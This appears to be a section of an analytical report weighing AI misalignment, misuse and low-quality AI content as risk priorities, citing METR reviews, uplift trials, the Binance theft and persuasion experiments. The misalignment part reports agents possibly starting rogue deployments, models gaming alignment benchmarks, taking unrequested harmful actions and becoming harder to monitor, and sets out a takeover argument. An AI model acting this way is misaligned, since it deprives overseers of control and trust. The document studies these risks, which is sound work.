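*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of the August report, is the most useful outside judgement of how serious the present risk is. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right.

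They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

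Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not investigate the company directly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after the company's comments but did not change their conclusions.

A deeper METR study of a related question shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such judgements. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers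 have to trust METR's judgement about what it showed.

Both sides can cite the October review. It agreed that the risk was low, which supports those who doubt that misalignment should come first. Those who would put it first can reply that limited capability protects only temporarily, and that the review found the more lasting protections inadequate.

### The case for putting it first

If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk should rise as models improve. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2, based mainly on access in September, and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the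 company's early-warning threshold for such automation. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, capability could grow faster than safeguards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, takes the argument much further. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) first claim that progress won't stop at human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. They then argue that systems far more capable than people will pursue goals persistently, and that those goals will very probably be wrong, since nobody knows how to specify safe goals and make a model adopt them. Such a system would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop anyone from interfering. They conclude that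 the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction.

The step about wrong goals is the hardest to test, and today's models give some evidence against it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most current models "pretty well aligned", and said in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person would be a close call. He was still very worried about future systems. Good behaviour in a model that people can still check and correct is weak evidence of how a model will behave when people can no longer judge its work.

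This is more serious because the harm could be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, and they did so with the incidents of 2026. UK AISI, for instance, no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. But after a permanent loss of control, the extreme outcome behind misalignment's high rank in expected-harm calculations, nobody could apply the lesson. A society that waits for a clear demonstration of catastrophic misalignment may get one too late to respond.

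Finally, the tools for measuring misalignment are poor, which is a reason to spend more on them now. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models to game them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI research by AI systems will produce a sudden jump in capability. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their underlying evidence so that other scientists can check the conclusions. This argument concerns the tractability of the problem as well as its size, since such research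 can start immediately.

### The case against putting it first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the best-known general argument against treating misalignment as the leading concern. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. After a new capability appears in a laboratory, companies must turn it into products, and users must then reorganise their work around those products. This goes slowly in hospitals, power stations and other places where errors have serious consequences, because people demand evidence of reliability first.

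Narayanan and Kapoor see the slow pace as a safeguard. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at many smaller tasks first, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They also distinguish capability from power. A very intelligent system can do little without permissions, money and access to machinery, so people can keep control through auditing, monitoring, restricted access and emergency shutdowns even if they never solve alignment perfectly. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict AI to prevent this one.

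*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) disputes the probabilities behind the case for putting misalignment first. An insurer can estimate how likely a young driver is to crash from the records of millions of earlier young drivers. The paper argues that forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable record, and no well-tested theory from which to calculate the answer. It concludes that their estimates rest on personal judgement and that governments shouldn't impose costly policies on that basis.

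The nearest thing to a base rate is a count of smaller failures. UK AISI recorded nine bad runs out of 43, and Anthropic found four incidents in a search of 481 million transcripts. The frequencies differ because UK AISI ran a single model through a hard security test with its safeguards off, while most models in Anthropic's transcripts had no chance to reach the internet. Neither frequency measures how often a failure of this kind would grow into a catastrophe.

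Another objection is that time and money are limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that alignment is unsolved and that building superintelligence without solving it would be extremely risky. But it recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, because it considers general intelligence remote. On this view, there is plenty of time, and work on the faults of today's models may produce insights that help later.

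### Replies, and whether 2026 has changed them

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the riskiest uses of AI can begin before the wider economy adopts it. AI companies use their newest agents internally, often before release, to work on code and research with access to valuable systems. A hospital's caution about new software doesn't slow this use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one.

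Narayanan and Kapoor's framework also accounts for the incidents. Most of what went wrong involved familiar security failures, such as a misconfigured network or a test with too much access, and these have known fixes. OpenAI's pause in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, can be read as ordinary controls working. This argument is persuasive for the incidents so far, all of which people detected and contained. It is less persuasive for future systems, because the controls depend on monitoring, and UK AISI finds that agents are becoming harder to monitor.

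Without a base rate, neither a confident estimate of 20 per cent nor one of 0.01 per cent is justified, so its absence doesn't settle whether misalignment should come first. As Price argued, decision-makers have to act on guesses when they have nothing better. The missing base rate is a stronger objection to expensive or drastic measures than to research and testing, which cost less and would improve the guesses.

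Later evidence has weakened the position in Brookings' commentary more than any other set out here. In July 2025, the commentary argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, and that improvement in the models had slowed. By autumn 2026, METR thought it plausible that models had reached an early-warning threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz repeated a figure that Claude leads 26 per cent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The recommendation to deal with urgent harms first might still be right, but it can no longer be based on the claim that there is plenty of time.

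Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on what models can't do. In late 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. The two groups agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a sufficiently strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. Their remaining disagreement is about whether such systems are coming soon and how quickly people would hand over control to them.

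Their research since then has focused on reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they wrote with Stephan Rabanser and others, found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in how consistently and predictably agents work. The paper dates from February, before the Mythos models, so it shows that they still held their position early in the year but not how they would interpret the summer's incidents.

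In *Will AI Harm Us?* (October 2026), the philosopher Gus Skorburg applies the reliability argument to the newer models. He contrasts AI agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which spent more than a decade becoming reliable in restricted areas before the public could use them and had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by June. AI agents have reached the public with great capability but much less reliability. Skorburg thinks this gap between capability and reliability protects against an AI takeover for now, because an agent that often makes mistakes would struggle to carry out a long, secret plan. He doesn't expect the gap to last, and he worries most about how people will reorganise human work around AI to close it.

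Those who already put misalignment first see the year's events as confirming their view. Yudkowsky and colleagues continue to call for an urgent response, and Cotra reports that the incidents and the pace of progress have persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon. The incidents support part of their case, because models took harmful actions outside the laboratory that nobody had requested. They don't show that any model had a lasting goal of its own or was trying to escape human control. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight, though monitoring can miss behaviour that a capable model has learned to hide.

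## Misuse: evidence and the case for and against putting it first

Misuse is easier to study than misalignment because it already happens every day. But criminals and hostile governments were breaking into computers and deceiving people long before AI, so a count of attacks doesn't show how much worse AI has made the problem. Analysts therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success.

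### How uplift turns into harm

For any one kind of attack, the harm that AI adds is:

added expected harm = number of attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm of one success

Suppose that 200 groups attempt an attack each year, and that AI raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The expected number of successes would triple from 0.2 to 0.6 a year, an increase of 0.4. How serious this is depends on the harm each success does. If each one costs its victims a million dollars, AI adds 400,000 dollars a year in expected losses, which is trivial for a whole economy, but if each one kills a million people, AI adds 400,000 expected deaths a year.

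A multiplier such as "three times as likely" also means little without the starting probability. Tripling a 10 per cent chance of success would add 40 successes in 200 attempts, a hundred times as many as in the first example.

AI may also change the number of attackers and the harm they would do. If 400 groups try instead of 200 because attacks are easier, the expected number of successes is 1.2 a year, and AI adds 1 expected success a year instead of 0.4. Trials with volunteers measure only the chance of success, so researchers have to estimate attacker numbers and harm from other evidence, and those estimates are much rougher.

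*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that access to AI improves people's performance, which trials do not always find.

### Exams and trials in biology

Much of the most careful work concerns biology, where a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. The simplest assessment is an exam, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on this test, even in their own specialities.

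An exam can't show whether a beginner would get the same benefit. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Existing tests may also miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that laboratory scientists deal with, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

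Zhang and colleagues therefore tested people as well as models. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so more practised users might have gained more. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

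Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, looked for the same advantage in a physical laboratory and mostly did not find it. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use AI models as well as the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

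AI may still have helped. The AI group tended to get further through the individual steps, and a statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with a slight disadvantage or a doubling, but a fourfold advantage like the one in the computer study looks unlikely.

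The trial also had less statistical power than its designers had planned, because so few people finished. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. The trial also left out trained scientists, who can judge a model's suggestions better than novices can and may gain more from them.

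*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. It found that the 2025 models used in the trial had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some of the participants' failures therefore came from bad advice rather than a lack of practical skill, and a new trial could find more uplift. Until someone publishes one, the best laboratory evidence is about models that are more than a year out of date.

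Older studies also suggest that results depend on the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, compares the trials published since 2023. A 2024 study with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and neither did an Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 4 improved results 1.70 times and Claude Opus 4 improved them 2.53 times. The tasks and sample sizes differ too much to show a clear trend. The firmest pattern comes from a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

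### Cyber tests and incident records

Cyberattacks have no laboratory stage, so a test can cover most of an attack. One benchmark uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. BeInCrypto's *AI Is 2x Better at Exploiting Smart Contract Flaws Than Catching Them* reports research by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72.2 per cent of the flaws, about twice the share it detected. Attempts cost an average of $1.22 per contract. The low price may matter more than the success rate, because it lets an attacker make many more attempts.

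A test of this kind usually has no defender who notices the intrusion and responds. It also measures what a model can do rather than uplift, which is how much the model adds to what people can do without it. A skilled human might have exploited many of the same flaws without the model.

Incident records cover real attacks, but they rarely show what would have happened without AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI. One entry, *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026), describes how hackers used AI to write realistic messages and impersonate people. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, calls AI's role in the theft "central" but doesn't estimate how likely the hackers were to succeed with messages they had written themselves. Records like this also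 miss attacks that nobody discovered and attacks in which nobody noticed the AI. The number of entries isn't a count of attacks either, since the monitor also includes an entry about Binance's AI systems blocking fraud.

### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record and involved AI, so it might seem like strong evidence for putting misuse first.

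By Binance's own account, the use of AI was one of several steps in the attack. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the intrusion took months and involved a tampered download for software developers and a fake recruitment process. Binance's internal AI tools then helped the attackers reach the devices of the engineers who worked on its wallets, where an exchange keeps its cryptocurrency.

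Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert focuses instead on Binance's own AI tools, saying that they became part of the hack and that it exposed the risks of fake interviews and of security failures in workplace AI.

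Such large thefts are not new. North Korean hackers had already stolen $6.75 billion in cryptocurrency over a decade, including $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, according to figures from the security firm CertiK in Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers 'Industrialized' Crypto Theft*. They stole more than $4 billion of that before the most recent 18 months. The attackers may also have used AI in ways that Binance did not see. According to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), researchers told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor's recent techniques suggest wider use of AI, perhaps for choosing targets.

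AI's share of the 6.3 billion dollar loss depends on how likely the attackers would have been to succeed without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that they had a 10 per cent chance of success with the AI tool. If their chance without it would have been 8 per cent, AI accounts for a fifth of their chance of success, and so for about 1.3 billion dollars of the loss. If it would have been only 1 per cent, AI accounts for nine tenths, or about 5.7 billion. No public evidence shows which is closer to the truth, so the full 6.3 billion is an upper limit on AI's share rather than an estimate of it.

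The case also differs from the usual picture of misuse, in which a criminal asks a chatbot for help and the model should refuse. The attackers instead exploited a tool that already had trusted access inside the company. Limiting that access would probably have helped more than teaching the model to recognise criminals.

### Can AI change people's minds?

Misuse also includes persuasion, such as scams and covert political campaigns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026. AI moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, where participants could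 give some of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This is worrying for misuse because a dishonest persuader could invent facts and lose little persuasiveness.

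Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These participants had also agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. Paying people to talk about a policy ensures that they receive the message, so the experiment measures only whether they accept it.

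In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested both steps. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it, mostly for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

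| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for 1,500 dollars a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Plausible range of that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| When participants answered | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |

One reason for the gap is that 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But low exposure can't explain the whole gap. If the covert argument had no effect on people who never encountered it, its average effect on the other 60 per cent was only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a discussion of the topic.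 The comparison also somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because participants answered before the conversation's effect had time to fade.

A one-point change could still matter, since one point among 100 million users is a million people. But the plausible range includes zero, and Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected views to be easy to move. Their result is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift its users' politics through ordinary chats. It is less reassuring about scams, because a scammer starts the conversation and needs only a few people to reply.

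Open persuasion can also compete with existing political methods. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, a campaign still has to get voters to talk to the chatbot, whereas advertisements reach people who didn't seek them out.

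### Why misuse might come first

The case for putting misuse first is that hostile people already exist, and some of them have money, patience and the protection of a state. The thefts that investigators attribute to North Korea show that such a group can keep attacking for a decade. This argument does not depend on whether AI models will ever develop harmful goals.

Better alignment doesn't remove the risk of misuse, since an obedient model also helps people who mean harm. Developers can train it to refuse some requests, but they have to decide which ones, and many questions about disease or computer security are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI is already increasing the number of people who could obtain rare knowledge useful for harming others.

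Misuse may also arrive earlier. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay written before GPT-4 was released, argues that people will use systems weaker than AGI to do serious harm well before any system can cause a catastrophe by itself. As a small example, it notes that OpenAI prevented its image generator DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people, but those were among the first things people made with the freely available Stable Diffusion.

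The essay applies this to a funder's estimate of a 15 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of AGI with catastrophic results. It argues that the estimate rests on an unstated assumption that people first survive the deliberate misuse of weaker systems. In the discussion that followed, the writer put the true figure "well below 5%" once that earlier danger is included. The logic is sound, but the number is hard to defend, because misuse alone would have to stop humanity from reaching the later danger in two thirds of cases to reduce 15 per cent to 5 per cent. The writer also relies on misuse slowing AI research and on defences against misuse making alignment easier, but gives no figures for either.

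Another argument for putting misuse first is that researchers can repeat an uplift trial with each generation of models, and developers can tighten their safeguards when a trial shows more uplift. No comparable trial exists for permanent loss of control. Work on misuse may therefore reduce risk more this year, even if misalignment is the larger danger in the long run.

### Why it might not

Sceptics reply that a lack of access to AI is rarely the main obstacle to a catastrophic attack. Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment, practice and a way to avoid the police. The 2025 laboratory trial supports this argument, since access to leading models did not measurably help novices finish the work. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology.

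SecureBio's researchers think this argument is too comforting. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that relying on a lack of laboratory experience is a weak security strategy, because some misuse needs only basic skills. Rodriguez and colleagues strengthen this reply with their reanalysis, which shows that faulty advice was part of what held the novices back. Newer models have corrected some of those faults. Both replies come from SecureBio, whose purpose is to reduce biological risk, and neither measures what a novice can do with a current model. Still, the bottleneck argument relies heavily on a trial with old models and few successes, which is weak evidence when a single success could do so much harm.

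Defenders also use AI. In the example of 200 attempts, suppose that attackers' AI raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and defenders' AI then halves it to 0.15 per cent. Together they add 0.1 successes a year, instead of the 0.4 that attackers' AI would add alone. Binance's AI systems blocked 10.53 billion dollars in risky funds between early 2025 and early 2026, according to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026). Binance also reports that simulated phishing attacks, which teach people to spot fraudulent messages, reduced its phishing rate from 3.2 to 0.4 per cent.

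Months later, the same company lost 6.3 billion dollars in one theft. The blocked sum does not measure how much criminals would otherwise have stolen, and a defence that stops millions of small frauds may still fail against one patient attacker. Like any internal AI tool, a defensive tool can also create new weaknesses when it has wide access. The balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so better defences are more reassuring about cyberattacks than about pandemics.

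The most important objection to putting misuse first is that a misaligned system would be harder to defend against than a human criminal. A criminal who relies on a commercial model has to get past the developer's monitoring and the model's own refusals, and can end up in prison. If a highly capable system has harmful goals, its refusals no longer offer protection, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. It might also be able to copy itself or work faster than the people trying to stop it.

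Commenters on the essay about misuse argued that nobody can solve misuse completely while ignoring misalignment, because an AI that refuses every harmful order must already be under control. They also doubted that misuse of weaker systems could threaten humanity's survival, which it would have to do to come before the alignment problem as the essay claims.

These replies are persuasive about the worst outcomes, but they assume that developers keep control over how their models are used. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't monitor users or cut them off, and people can remove much of the training that makes the model refuse. The essay's writer also suggested that someone might order each new system to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, which would lead to dangerous behaviour sooner than innocent instructions would. A commenter answered that it would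 do so only slightly sooner, so preventing such orders would gain little time to solve the control problem.

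## Low-quality AI content: evidence and the case for and against putting it first

People agree that AI slop exists but disagree about how much there is and how much harm it does. Both are hard to measure. A detector can estimate whether AI wrote a page, but not whether anyone checked it before publishing, which is what matters under Willison's definition. Most of the figures below therefore measure AI use, an unknown share of which is slop.

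### Correcting for detector error

AI detectors look for patterns in wording that are more typical of AI than of people, and they make two kinds of mistake. They flag some human writing as AI, and they miss some AI writing. The true-positive rate is the share of AI-written items that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written items that it wrongly flags. An analyst who knows both rates can work back from the flagged share to the true one:

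true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a 90 per cent true-positive rate and a 5 per cent false-positive rate flags 8 per cent of pages. The true share of AI-written pages is then (8 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 3.5 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 35 would be AI-written, and the detector would flag about 32 of them. It would also flag about 48 of the 965 human-written pages, so most of its flags would be wrong.

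When AI text is rare, the estimate of its true share depends heavily on the detector's false-positive rate. If that rate were 1 per cent instead of 5, the same 8 per cent of flagged pages would imply a true share of 7.9 per cent. The correction matters much less when AI text is common. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 4.2 per cent and a miss rate of 0.6 per cent for Surfer, the detector behind one widely quoted estimate. At those rates, if Surfer flags half of a set of articles, the true share is about 48 per cent.

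A detector's error rate on test texts may not hold on the real web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set their main detector to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent on standard samples of human writing. They also ran it on pages archived before 2022, when the web held hardly any AI text. It flagged as AI-generated 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of the pages that mixed English with another language. They used these old pages to estimate a separate false-positive rate for each kind of page.

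Undetected AI text is a growing problem because free detectors struggle with new models. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) found that their open-source detector missed every test website written by some models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The formula for estimating the true share of AI text from the flagged share can't correct for this, because it divides by zero if the detector's true-positive rate falls as low as its false-positive rate. A commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small comparison, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the open-source one.

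### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay and colleagues have the most careful estimate for the web as a whole. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for both kinds of error. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

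Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' figure of 32.8 per cent for English-only pages, especially as both teams used the same open detector and archive. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for AI text the detector missed, but that explains little of the gap. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human pages and catches about 72 per cent of AI ones, roughly as it did on test texts, correcting for these errors raises the estimate from 10 per cent to only about 13.

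The rest of the gap probably comes from where each team set the detector's cut-off and which pages it counted. For example, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. For now, the evidence supports a range of roughly a tenth to a third of English-language pages.

Estimates are higher for new material because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the latest results from the marketing agency Graphite, which tracks new articles. The Decoder covers a study of new websites by researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University. Researchers He and Govindan counted sites on which most of the informational text came from AI with little human input.

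| Material | Period | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in all languages | August 2026 | about 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| New English-language websites, wholly or partly AI-generated | mid-2025 | about 35% | The Decoder |
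| New English-language articles, mostly AI-generated | early 2025 to March 2026 | about 50% | Axios |
| Websites archived in 2026, mostly AI-generated | January to July 2026 | at least 20.9% | He and Govindan |

The study's publisher, Pew Research Center, says that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, so the third row is less reliable than it looks.

Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the whole web has risen faster than before. Both can be true because, if half of all new articles come from AI, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising until it also reaches half. But a steady flow of new articles would not make that rise speed up, so AI has probably also spread to other pages, such as small business sites. Visokay and colleagues found the highest share, 27.5 per cent, on the sites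 with the fewest important links pointing to them, and the lowest, 11.6 per cent, on the most central sites.

### What people see

AI-generated articles make up a smaller share of search results than of new articles, at least in some search engines. In Graphite's 2025 figures, which UTS (2026) repeats, 14 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google Search were AI-generated. The figure was 12 per cent in May 2024, so it barely changed while AI's share of new articles was rising. Graphite also found that 82 per cent of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were human-written.

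Bing did less well. In 2025 the researchers He and Govindan sent it 10,000 how-to questions, and for 43.8 per cent of them at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly AI-written site. The true figure is probably higher, because fewer than a third of the sites in the results had enough suitable text to classify. Bing ranked the mostly AI-written sites only slightly lower than other sites, with a median rank of 12 against 11.

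For video, the gap between production and viewing is harder to measure. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up eight providers' counts to get about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, about 3.8 billion of them from Grok Imagine. Many of those may never have been watched by anyone but the person who made them.

For Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, researchers opened a new TikTok account, watched the first 500 videos and classed 294 of them, or 59 per cent, as slop. The same test on YouTube Shorts gave 21 per cent. Among videos under popular TikTok tags, the share ranged from 57.4 per cent for children's content to 1.3 per cent for fashion. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, used one account per platform and counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals as slop, so the 59 per cent figure is weak evidence of what an established user sees. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch,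 Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the research group AI Forensics found AI content in about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on TikTok and Instagram.

Music shows the widest gap between uploads and listening, and the French streaming company Deezer publishes figures for both. In April 2025, AI generated 18 per cent of the tracks that Deezer received each day, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). By July 2026 the share had passed half (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*; Paste Magazine, *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*). Yet AI tracks account for under 3 per cent of streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

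Even that 3 per cent share of streams overstates the audience for AI tracks. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across the whole catalogue. Fraudsters typically have bots play the tracks to collect royalties. If 85 per cent of their streams were fraudulent, AI tracks would account for only about half a per cent of genuine listening. The fraud is misuse, although the tracks may also be slop.

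AI-generated music can reach many people even if it makes up a small share of listening. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data showed that 57 per cent of people had some (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). The 57 per cent may include people with only one such track.

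### Why cheap content costs readers so much

Making an item with AI costs almost nothing, and readers bear most of the remaining burden because they have to spend time working out that it is worthless. An item that wastes 30 seconds for each of 10,000 people wastes about 83 hours in total, worth nearly 1,700 dollars at 20 dollars an hour. The publisher bears none of that loss, and makes a profit if the item cost ten cents to make and earned a dollar from advertising.

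Low costs also let a publisher afford more failures. Suppose a successful video earns 500 dollars. If each video costs 100 dollars to make, the publisher breaks even when one in five succeeds. At ten cents each, one success in 5,000 is enough, and the other 4,999 videos still take up space in search results and feeds. In a discussion that Brookings (2026) published, a speaker described YouTube tutorials that recommend making children's videos in bulk because something will eventually trend.

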